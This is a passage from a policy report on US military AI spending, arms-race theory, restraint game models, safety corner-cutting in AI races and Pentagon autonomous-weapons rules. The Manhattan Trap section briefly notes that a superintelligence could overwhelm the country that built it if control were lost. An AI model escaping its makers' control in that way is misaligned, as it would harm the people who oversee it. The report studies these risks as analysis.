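Commercial progress would have pushed up spending on AI software and computing even without a rival. More than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel used the department's chatbot platform within about five months of its launch in December 2025. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at CSET, called the department's access to advanced commercial models "an inevitability". Officials justify the $46 billion mostly by arguing that the department wastes money by buying scattered clusters of chips, an argument that any large company might make for its own computing budget.

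Companies also stood to gain from the China argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology firms promoted it while winning Pentagon business. Palantir's contracts were worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI, received a $249 million deal in 2022. The national commission's members included senior people from Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all of which sold cloud computing. CEPA regards most declarations of an arms race as political rhetoric, used in part to press for more spending. But these companies had the same interest in 2020 and 2021, when it did little to raise the Pentagon's headline requests, so lobbying probably explains who received the contracts better than it explains the jump in 2027.

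Rivalry between the armed services mostly affects who controls the money. The Army, Navy and Air Force each want drones suited to their own work, and a central command with its own purchasing powers would threaten their budgets. The Senate committee spread its drone money across the services, while Hegseth was trying to bring drone operations together. Competing services may buy overlapping systems, which would raise total spending, but they can also underfund a joint programme that none of them runs, as may have happened to Replicator.

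### Evidence that could separate the causes

The war with Iran came too late to have caused most of the increase. It began in late February 2026, and Trump had settled on a $1.5 trillion defence budget by 7 January. The war may have changed some details of the drone request, which the Pentagon published in April. Ukraine's experience and the September 2025 parade both came early enough to have contributed.

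Some of the Pentagon's planned purchases suit a war with China better than others. Small one-way attack drones, which the request emphasises, resemble the weapons both armies use in Ukraine. Most could not reach Taiwan from an American base, although Taiwanese troops could fire them at a landing force. The $13.5 billion for logistics fits the Pacific better. It would pay for leased sites, thousands of modular containers and commercial transport, so that drone units could keep working under attack without military ships and aircraft to move them. The defences at 250 sites would be useful against nearly any adversary.

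Researchers could also compare the United States with countries that have no military rivalry with China. European governments worried about Russia are buying large numbers of drones too. If drones' share of their budgets is growing about as fast as in the United States, fear of China is not needed to explain most of the American increase. If the American share has grown much faster than that of otherwise similar forces, fear of China becomes a more likely cause.

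Nobody can put a defensible percentage on how much of the increase in US military AI spending came from fear of China until someone publishes the Pentagon's own planning papers. Those would be the best evidence, because they would show whether staff used a simulated war over Taiwan to work out how many drones to request, and whether the numbers changed after the parade. Fear of China was probably the main reason for Replicator and an important one for the JAIC, but those were small programmes. It looks like one of several causes of the 2027 request, and the war in Ukraine probably did more to determine what the Pentagon wanted to buy.

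### Scharre's case against the term "arms race"

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, made a three-part argument against the idea of an AI arms race. He was responding to people like Will Roper, the Air Force's chief buyer, who warned in 2020 of a "digital arms race with China".

He first argues that AI is unlike the weapons countries accumulate in an arms race, such as battleships or missiles, which each side can count and try to match. AI is a general-purpose technology, and countries gain from it as they gained from industrialisation. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but grew by only 7 per cent in Russia. The early industrialisers became much stronger militarily as a result, though largely through factories and railways, which are not weapons.

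Scharre said in a podcast interview with Rodriguez that AI takes up roughly 1 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. He also argues that military spending has not grown fast enough to count as an arms race, using Wallace's threshold of 10 per cent a year after inflation, about double the normal rate. He prefers to call the US-Chinese contest an "adoption competition".

### Does the 2027 request change the answer?

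The objection about countable weapons has weakened. AI is still a general-purpose technology, but the Pentagon now wants to spend tens of billions of dollars on drones and interceptors, which a rival can count and match. A drone arms race is therefore possible without an AI arms race.

AI's share of the budget depends on what counts as AI. The $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems would be 4 per cent of a $1.45 trillion budget. Adding the $74.2 billion for drones and related systems brings the share to about 9 per cent. But much of this money can be spent over several years. If the Pentagon spread the $46 billion for computing evenly over four years, AI and command systems would take about 1.7 per cent of the 2027 budget, near Scharre's figure. The share could be lower if Congress refuses the reconciliation money.

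Of Scharre's three points, the one about AI's small share of defence spending seems the weakest. Even if the share is small, there could still be an arms race. Nuclear warheads were a small part of American defence spending during the nuclear arms race of the Cold War. Private companies also pay for most AI development, so a military can gain a great deal of capability without much of the cost appearing in the defence budget.

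Growth in total spending is harder to dismiss. The full request would raise the Pentagon's budget by about 42 per cent, or nearly 40 per cent after inflation, far above Wallace's threshold. Without the reconciliation money, the budget would be about $1.1 trillion, roughly 8 per cent above 2026 and perhaps 5 per cent after inflation, which is close to a normal rate of growth. But Congress had already added a great deal of one-time money in 2026. The 2025 budget was about $850 billion, so even the smaller budget would mean average growth of about 14 per cent a year over two years, or around 11 per cent after inflation.

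American military spending has recently grown at roughly the pace of an arms race. It had not done so when Scharre wrote in 2021. But two years is a short period, and the senators behind the draft bill see the increase partly as catching up after years of weak budgets. They note that their bill would put defence spending at 3.22 per cent of the economy, well below the Cold War average.

Most of the growth has little to do with AI. The reconciliation request includes $36 billion mostly for military housing and other buildings, which are not part of a race with China. China's official defence budget has recently grown by about 7 per cent a year, which is between Wallace's normal rate and his threshold for an arms race. The Pentagon also promotes the plan in its budget presentation as a way to create "hundreds of thousands of jobs", so some of the pressure comes from domestic politics, which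 does not count towards an arms race under Wallace's test.

On this evidence, Scharre is still right that there is no AI arms race in Wallace's sense. The case for a drone arms race is stronger, and it would become very strong if Congress funded most of the request and China responded with a similar increase.

Scharre worries about a different kind of race, an "arms race in speed", in which each military hands more decisions to machines because the other has done so. A budget test would miss this race because it might cost very little. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he recalled that Work used to ask how the United States should respond if competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions are bad but faster.

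### Are the two sides responding to each other?

Two countries can increase their forces at the same time without reacting to each other. The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson developed a simple model that shows the difference. Let *A* be American military spending and *C* Chinese spending. In the simplest version, the changes from one year to the next are:

ΔA = *kC* − *aA* + *g*

ΔC = *lA* − *cC* + *h*

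The terms *kC* and *lA* represent each side's reaction to what the other has. The terms *aA* and *cC* represent the burden of existing spending, which holds back further growth. The terms *g* and *h* cover everything else that drives spending, such as ambition, grievances, new technology or industrial lobbying. If *k* and *l* are zero, both budgets can still grow because of *g* and *h*, but the countries are modernising in parallel. If both are positive, there is a reciprocal build-up, which levels off if *kl* is less than *ac* because the burden of spending outweighs the reactions.

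If *k* is 0.1, an unexpected $10 billion increase in Chinese spending would lead the United States to spend $1 billion more than planned the next year. To estimate *k* for military AI, researchers would need many years of comparable figures from both countries. They lack these figures because the Pentagon keeps changing its categories and the public Chinese figures come from incomplete contract notices.

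The evidence of reciprocity is better for individual decisions, in which one side treated the other's actions as a reason to act. The Pentagon presented Replicator as a response to China's numerical advantage, and the alarm over China's 2025 military parade suggests another US reaction. Chinese strategists had earlier studied the US Third Offset Strategy and Project Maven with concern.

But both countries are also learning from the same wars. Kempkey and colleagues think that smaller conflicts probably speed up military AI competition, because they demonstrate new capabilities and spread them. If Chinese and American officers both watch a cheap drone destroy a tank in Ukraine, both may order more drones. Their budgets would then rise together, and an analyst could mistake this for one country reacting to the other. Logistics is an even clearer case, since each military has good reason to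 automate its warehouses whatever the other does.

The Pentagon's April request offers a possible test of whether American plans affect what the PLA buys. If the PLA's purchases of defences against large drone swarms rose sharply over the following year, particularly around Taiwan, that would suggest it was responding to the Americans. If a similar rise began before the request, after a new tactic appeared in Ukraine, that would suggest it was learning from the war. So far, the evidence that each side's plans influence the other's thinking is good, but the evidence that this influence determines how much either spends is much weaker.

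### Do arms races lead to war?

Wallace thought the link between arms races and war was very strong. In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), he examined 99 serious disputes between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 disputes preceded by an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with three of the other 71.

Other scholars soon challenged these results. Wallace had split the world wars into pairs of countries and counted each pair separately, so a few enormous wars supplied many of his cases. Paul Diehl counted the disputes again in 1983, using a different measure of military build-ups. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and that more than three-quarters of the wars had no such build-up before them. Susan Sample later found that build-ups made war more likely before the Second World War, but not after it. Nuclear weapons, which both the United States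 and China have, may be the reason.

Even a strong correlation between arms races and war would leave the cause uncertain, because governments buy weapons when they expect a war. Britain rearmed in the late 1930s because of Hitler, and not rearming would hardly have made war less likely. Kempkey and colleagues think the effect of faster AI competition on the risk of a great-power war depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence, which nobody yet knows. A build-up probably makes a crisis somewhat more dangerous, particularly if one side believes it is about to lose its lead. But the United States and China could have a crisis over Taiwan with or without an arms race.

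## Why does fear of a rival make restraint difficult?

The third premise of the officials' argument is that China would carry on with military AI even if the United States held back. Restraint here means choosing to delay, limit or forgo a military use of AI that a country could field. China's response is hard to predict because the United States has never held back on a large scale. But a government can have good reason to race even if its rival would gladly stop, and a simple game shows when.

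### A game with two players

Suppose the United States and China must each choose between restraint and racing on some military use of AI, and neither knows what the other will do. The numbers below are invented and show how good each outcome is for the country making the choice.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both countries do best if both restrain, because they save money, have time to test their systems and give each other less to fear. The second-best outcome for a country is to race alone, which gives it an edge but costs money and alarms its rival. The third-best is for both to race, because each spends just as much but gains little. The worst is to restrain while the rival races.

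Let *p* be the chance that the rival restrains. On average, restraint is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if *p* is above 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 60 per cent should race, even though it would much rather both sides stopped.

In Shanahan's scenario, a government that shows restraint alone faces a fully AI-enabled adversary without such a force of its own, so this worst outcome might be worth −4 instead of 0. Restraint is then worth 4*p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 8*p* − 4, which beats racing only if *p* is above 6/7, or about 86 per cent. Suppose each government thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the other will show restraint. Both then show restraint if the worst outcome is worth 0, but race if it is worth −4. Greater fear of being left behind is enough to change their choice, even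 if neither becomes greedier or more suspicious.

The −4 also makes mistaken restraint much worse than mistaken racing. A country that races against a rival that was always going to restrain itself loses one point, getting 3 instead of 4, while a country that restrains itself against a rival that was always going to race loses six. Officials who believe in those payoffs will lean towards alarm even if they are honest and well informed.

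If the worst outcome is again worth 0 but the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, being ahead is better than mutual restraint. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint however likely the rival is to restrain. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they could have had 4 each if both had restrained.

| Payoff for racing alone | Payoff for restraining alone | Restraint pays if the chance of the rival's restraint is above |
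|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 3 | −4 | 6/7 |
| 5 | 0 | Never |

Game theorists call the bottom row a prisoner's dilemma. The other two rows are trust dilemmas, in which each player wants to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will too.

### Which game is real?

Shanahan described a prisoner's dilemma when he said that the United States had to speed up "regardless of what China does or does not do". But his 15-year scenario supports only the −4, the payoff for holding back while the rival races. A country that fears being left behind should still hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will too. To justify speeding up regardless of what China does, one must also believe that the United States is better off racing alone than it would be if both countries held back.

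It is reasonable to prefer an American lead to mutual restraint, because a lead might deter China from attacking Taiwan and restraint might not. Part of the case against this view is that leads in AI don't last. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that a leader often speeds up its competitors. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, but the release showed that the approach worked. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. If a rival catches up that fast, a country that races alone benefits only briefly, then spends years in a world where both race. Arbel and Tokson concede that stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines are different, because those leads depend on manufacturing skill and have lasted for decades.

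Hegseth has been more explicit about the payoffs than Shanahan was. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose goals do not quite match those of its users. Paul Scharre argued nearly the opposite in Foreign Affairs (2019). He thought each country was in less danger from falling behind than from the perception of a race, which would make everyone rush to deploy unsafe AI. In the game, his view corresponds to a lower payoff when both countries race. If that payoff falls from 2 to 1, the threshold in the original version drops from 2/3 to 1/2.

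The −4 is also too low for most of the choices Washington faces, since nobody proposes giving up military AI altogether. A country that only delays one autonomous weapon for more testing might score 1 if its rival does not wait, which also lowers the threshold to 1/2.

So far both players have had the same payoffs, but China's may differ from America's. If Beijing wants Taiwan badly enough, racing alone could be worth 5 to China even if it is worth only 3 to the United States. China would then race whatever Washington did, and Washington, knowing this, should race too. The third premise is therefore mainly a claim about what China wants, and American officials cannot establish it by describing their fears. The PLA's writing suggests both ambition over Taiwan and fear of American forces, so it does not show whether China would race even if the United States did not.

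Someone who believes the race is a prisoner's dilemma can still support diplomacy. In his March 2019 written testimony (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2019), Shanahan promised "vigorous dialogue and multilateral cooperation" on the safe and lawful use of military AI. An agreement that both sides could enforce would raise each side's payoff from 2 to 4. But a promise without enforcement would be useless, since each side would do better by breaking it. In a trust dilemma, a promise can be enough if the other side believes it.

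### A race in which everyone cuts safety

The game treats racing as a single choice, but a country can race more or less recklessly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competitors would give up. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

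In one model of an AI race, a team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* = 0, and it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose *n* teams have all chosen the same level of safety, *s*, and none knows its own capability or any other team's. One team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. This raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and turning a loss into a win is worth *se*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds *ε* to the risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain is larger than this reduction as long as *s* is above *μ*/(*en*), so every team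 keeps cutting until its safety falls to that level.

With two bitter enemies and *μ* = 1, each team settles at half of full safety, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both had kept full safety, both would have been better off with the same chance of winning, because their equal cuts to safety gave neither an advantage.

Better information usually makes things worse. The percentages here come from putting numbers into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues:

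| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, *e* = 1, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has reason to gamble, since it will probably lose if it is careful. When all capabilities are public, the leader knows exactly how close the runner-up is. If the leader chose a safety level higher than its lead divided by *e*, the enmity between the teams, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and total enmity (*e* = 1), the leader therefore adopts a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80 per cent risk of disaster. Teams with no information about capabilities cannot tell that the race is this close.

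The table also shows that the danger tends to rise with enmity and the number of teams. The danger is lower when *μ* is high, because a team then gains little by cutting corners against a more capable rival.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that the side behind takes more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that a player's position and the opponent's behaviour both affected the outcome. But these patterns came from exploring the data, not from tests planned in advance. The race was also short, and the risk fell only on the player who took it.

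The result about information is less secure. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. The firms find it harder to keep to a slower pace when their capabilities are hidden. In the older model, the teams choose only once and cannot cooperate, so they can use information only to compete harder. Rivals that interact repeatedly can also use it to check that the other side is still holding back. Knowing more about the PLA could therefore make Americans more reckless or more patient, depending on whether the two governments are trying to slow down together.

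### Where the model fits armies badly

Armstrong and colleagues thought their model could apply to other technology races, especially those that give a large advantage to whoever finishes first. Most military AI does not offer that advantage. Arbel and Tokson point out that the race to develop it has no finish line. If the PLA fields a system for controlling drones six months after the United States does, the PLA can still use it, and both countries will be working on a better one.

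In the model, a disaster is equally bad for everybody, but in real armies the side that fields a bad weapon often suffers most from it. A drone that attacks its own troops is mainly a problem for the army that bought it, so officers have good reason to want it fixed. Even militaries that care little about law or ethics may keep human control because of the risks, as Defense One (2018) noted. But this self-interest does not prevent every kind of harm, because an army may care much less about foreign civilians than about its own soldiers, and a machine that starts a war by accident harms both sides.

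The model also assumes that safety only slows a team down. Some precautions do, such as waiting for a person to approve each shot, but others improve the weapon. A missile that has passed realistic tests, for example, is more likely to hit its target. In Kempkey and colleagues' study of smaller wars, the pressure to deploy unsafe AI depends partly on how much performance a military would have to sacrifice for safety, and on how strongly it prefers reliable and predictable systems. Safety and performance hardly conflict in a warehouse program, but they may conflict severely in a defence against missiles that are seconds away.

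The model understates the risk of military AI in one respect, because it assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In a war, both sides would use their AI at once. Two systems that had each worked well in tests could still react badly to each other, and neither country could have tested for that without the other's help.

### The missile gap and the opposite mistake

Whether a country should restrain depends on *p*, and governments have misjudged their rivals badly in both directions.

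In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. The following August, US intelligence estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. Politicians warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By September 1961, helped by photographs from the first spy satellites, the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviets seem to have had about four operational missiles, and the United States had more.

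The analysts had some basis for their figures. In 1958 they estimated what Soviet industry was capable of building, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the worst interpretation by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. American spy planes had found little sign of a large deployment, but they had photographed only part of an enormous country. Observers can just as easily mistake the military AI China could build for the AI it is building, and Chinese arms makers have as much reason to boast as Khrushchev had.

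Kennedy's administration learned within months of taking office that the missile gap was imaginary, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviets then expanded their own force, and by about 1970 they had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States. The American build-up may have encouraged theirs, though the Soviets might have expanded anyway, especially after their humiliation over Cuba in 1962.

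The United States made the opposite mistake with biological weapons, underestimating the Soviet programme. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected a violation, but Western intelligence agencies understood the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989.

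Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons agency Biopreparat who defected in 1992, later said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were also secretly developing biological weapons. If he was telling the truth, Soviet scientists had overestimated their rival, as Americans had during the missile-gap scare, since the United States really had ended its offensive biological weapons program.

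Restraint turned out to be much less harmful to the United States than a payoff of −4. The United States could deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons, and Nixon's government had doubted that biological weapons had much military use. It could therefore safely give up these weapons without trusting Moscow. This is one of the better precedents for restraint in military AI, but it applies only to uses of AI that a country can do without.

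AI programmes, like the laboratories of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, are harder to spy on than missiles. Satellites eventually settled the argument about the missile gap because launch sites are large and hard to hide. Satellites cannot show what software can do, so Washington could overestimate or underestimate the PLA's AI capabilities and not find out for years.

### Does talk of a race create one?

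Some scholars think that talk of a race is one cause of racing. In November 2017, two years before Shanahan described his scenario, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018) that such language could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance and raise the risk of conflict. They said the rhetoric also reflected real changes, including competition for scarce researchers and China's announcement that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

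Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as finding it plausible that AI will reach a point where the leader can hold its advantage indefinitely.

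China's published policy gives him some support. According to Transformer, China's main plan for spreading AI through the economy does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and the state has not gathered computing power into one place, as a national project to build either would require. People also claimed that China was racing before there was good evidence for it. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

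In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Matthew Rendall, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise see no clear sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They think China may feel compelled to try if Americans keep saying that it already is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also denies that a race to AGI is under way, but it is not independent confirmation, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote it.

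China would have military AI programmes whatever Americans said. The PLA has put thousands of AI contracts out to private and state firms, and it wants better targeting and submarine detection for a possible war over Taiwan. This does not contradict Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was writing about superintelligence. People in Washington often cite ordinary Chinese military programmes as proof that China is racing for superintelligence. Some critics make the reverse mistake and treat doubts about superintelligence as doubts about the PLA.

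American actions, such as Project Maven, have surely influenced the PLA more than American words. If Congress paid for tens of billions of dollars' worth of drones and the Pentagon called this "strategic competition", the term Shanahan prefers, Chinese planners would still judge the threat by the drones.

The effect of race rhetoric depends on which game the two countries are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides race whatever officials say. In a trust dilemma, each side acts on what it expects the other to do, so a public American promise to accelerate "regardless" makes China expect less restraint and gives it more reason to race. When China does race, the Americans who predicted it will feel that they were right all along. Arbel and Tokson call this kind of belief a "hyperstition", meaning a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. Many people who think race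 language is harmless probably believe that the two countries are already in a prisoner's dilemma.

Talk of a race can also affect arguments inside each country. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". Transformer reports that a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, and it concerns civilian AI, but one would expect such an effect, because a Chinese official who wants to wait for more tests has to explain, just as an American one does, what happens if the other side doesn't wait.

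*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines how companies and politicians use the race to justify removing oversight of AI. Abiri calls this bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country gives up safeguards and is supposed to gain a lasting lead, faster innovation and better national security. He thinks it gets none of these. His best evidence is against the lasting lead, since the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. If leads last only months, gaining one isn't worth permanently giving up a safeguard.

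Abiri's argument applies only partly to weapons. He draws on the civilian economy, including environmental standards for cars, to claim that good rules can speed up innovation. A car company may discover a better engine while trying to meet a new standard, whereas an army that has to spend a year testing a drone may discover a fault, which is valuable, but also gets the drone a year later. Whether the Pentagon has cut its safeguards because of China can be determined only from its conduct, not from a theory of races.

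### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman address the strongest argument for racing, which concerns superintelligence. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the wartime Manhattan Project to build AGI. Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind such proposals and argue that, under those assumptions, racing is a terrible idea.

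A race to superintelligence makes sense only if the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed enemy, and if governments understand this. If both conditions hold and an American project is close to success, Chinese leaders would expect to lose their nuclear deterrent and perhaps their independence. They might well decide to bomb or hack the project's data centres while they still could, or to steal the model.

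The United States could avoid a Chinese attack on its superintelligence project if China had not grasped the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. The United States could try to hide its project, but the large amounts of chips and electricity it needs would make that hard. China might also choose not to attack if it were confident enough of winning, but that would require a very close race, in which neither side could spare any time for safety.

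Winning the race would also create problems for the United States. A system able to overwhelm the armed forces of a great power could also overwhelm the country that built it, if its makers lost control. The advantage would be decisive only if the system improved too quickly for rivals to catch up, and engineers would then have very little time to learn how to control it. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over China, which could end the democracy the project was meant to defend.

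Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and restraining alone 0. With these values, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The threshold is this low because mutual restraint is valued at 10, and someone who doubts the dangers of racing could choose a lower value, which would raise the threshold.

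Another example from Katzke and Futerman shows how a careful government might still race. Suppose the United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it doesn't, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers equally disastrous. A government that cares mainly about its own survival will build the superintelligence because that carries the lower risk. Katzke and Futerman answer that an agreement could reduce both risks, which is true if each side can check that the other is keeping to it.

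The threat of a preventive attack is probably the weakest part of the argument. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, and they expect many politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think an attack becomes more likely if one side's AI is visibly improving itself very quickly. James Fearon, writing in the Perry World House and RAND collection, doubts that even superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power's countermeasures. If he is right, China has less reason to attack, but the United States also has much less reason to race.

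Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that a country with a healthy lead can give up part of it to improve safety, whereas one that is level with its rival cannot. The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this, because when capabilities are public, the leader's safety rises with its lead. But the lead has to be large, and the leader has to be willing to give it up. America's lead in publicly available models is not large. A government that has spent years saying that speed wins may also find it hard to announce that it will slow down.

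### How much carries over to ordinary military AI?

Most of the argument in Katzke and Futerman's "The Manhattan Trap" does not apply to drones, targeting software or logistics. The paper itself says that if AI improves military power gradually, other states can keep up and nobody gains a decisive advantage. China would not attack the United States over a better way of scheduling the Pentagon's repairs. A faulty targeting program can kill many people, but it will not take control of the country that uses it.

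If AI offers no decisive advantage, though, the case for racing regardless of the risks also fails. An official who argues that a year's delay in fielding a drone swarm would be fatal because AI will bring total dominance cannot then dismiss the dangers of such a powerful technology on the grounds that this is only a drone swarm. When Esper spoke of an advantage lasting "many, many years", he attributed some of the stakes of superintelligence to a programme that was mostly helicopter maintenance and image recognition.

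The incentives also differ from one use of AI to another. China will automate its warehouses whatever the Pentagon does, and there is no reason to want it to stop. Cyber tools probably come closest to a prisoner's dilemma, because they are useful to a country that alone has them, and a rival cannot easily see whether anyone has given them up. For cyber tools, the third premise is very likely right, and unilateral American restraint would mostly help China.

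The case against restraint is weakest where an accident would hurt both sides. If an AI system misread a radar signal and recommended a nuclear launch, the country that fielded it first would have gained nothing by being first. Each government has good reason to keep such a system out of its own nuclear command even if the other does not. The case is less clear for a drone swarm that chooses its own targets in the Taiwan Strait, which might win a battle but might also start a war that neither government wanted. How China would respond to American restraint on such weapons is very uncertain, and officials who say they know are guessing.

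## Has the push for speed weakened testing and human control?

The fourth premise of the officials' argument is that adopting AI faster lowers the overall risk to the United States, even after allowing for the dangers of haste. But in a 2019 warning about unsafe AI, summarised in CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), Paul Scharre argued that countries rushing to win would endanger themselves as much as their opponents.

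Armies had already seen automated weapons go wrong. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 after the software misidentified the planes as missiles, killing three airmen. The Patriot had been in service for nearly two decades, so rushed development did not cause the errors, and years of testing had not prevented them. But the crews had very little time and trusted their screens. Weapons that have had less testing would probably cause more such accidents.

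Delays in supplying equipment can also lead to deaths. In February 2005, when roadside bombs were killing many Americans in Iraq, Marines there asked for more than a thousand mine-resistant vehicles, but the Pentagon did not make them its top priority until May 2007. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, thinks the Pentagon has made a similar mistake with AI and has historically used too little of it. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* says the prevailing view in Washington is that delay is itself a strategic risk, because it could weaken US readiness and the ability to deter an attack.

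Whether it is more dangerous to delay a weapon or to field it untested depends on the weapon and on whether the country is at war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new defence against drones would save five soldiers a month and that a proper test takes six months. Waiting for the test would mean 30 more deaths. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the test would reveal a fault that would otherwise kill 50 people, it would save five lives on average, so the army should field the system now. In peacetime the same delay would cause no deaths unless it led an adversary to attack, so the test is probably worth doing. But if an untested system has even a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a war that kills 100,000 people, a test that would catch the problem saves 100 lives on average and is worth doing even in wartime.

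### What the American safeguards require

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. For a gun that defends a ship against missiles, the appropriate level might be an officer deciding when to switch it on. The directive leaves room for argument about what is appropriate in other cases.

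The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, once before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. It also requires "rigorous" checks of hardware and software, "realistic" operational tests, and clear procedures for operators to switch functions on and off. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process but imposed no major new limits.

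The directive also requires AI in weapons to follow ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, which say that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. One principle calls for "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences", as the Arms Control Association noted. But engineers applying the reliability principle still need someone to set an acceptable failure rate.

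In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use a weapon in conditions as close to combat as the testers can manage, because a weapon that works for its engineers in good weather may fail when a tired crew uses it in the rain. The armed services run most of these tests. In 1983 Congress created a separate office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to check whether the tests were realistic and to report to Congress on the results. By law, a major weapons programme cannot enter full production until the director has reported on it.

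Directive 3000.09 covers weapons but not decision-support systems such as Maven, so much of the AI in use today falls outside these rules. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system. That would close a gap, since a commander who approves hundreds of software-generated targets a day may be exercising less judgment than the gunner of an automated cannon.

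### The cuts and the January 2026 strategy

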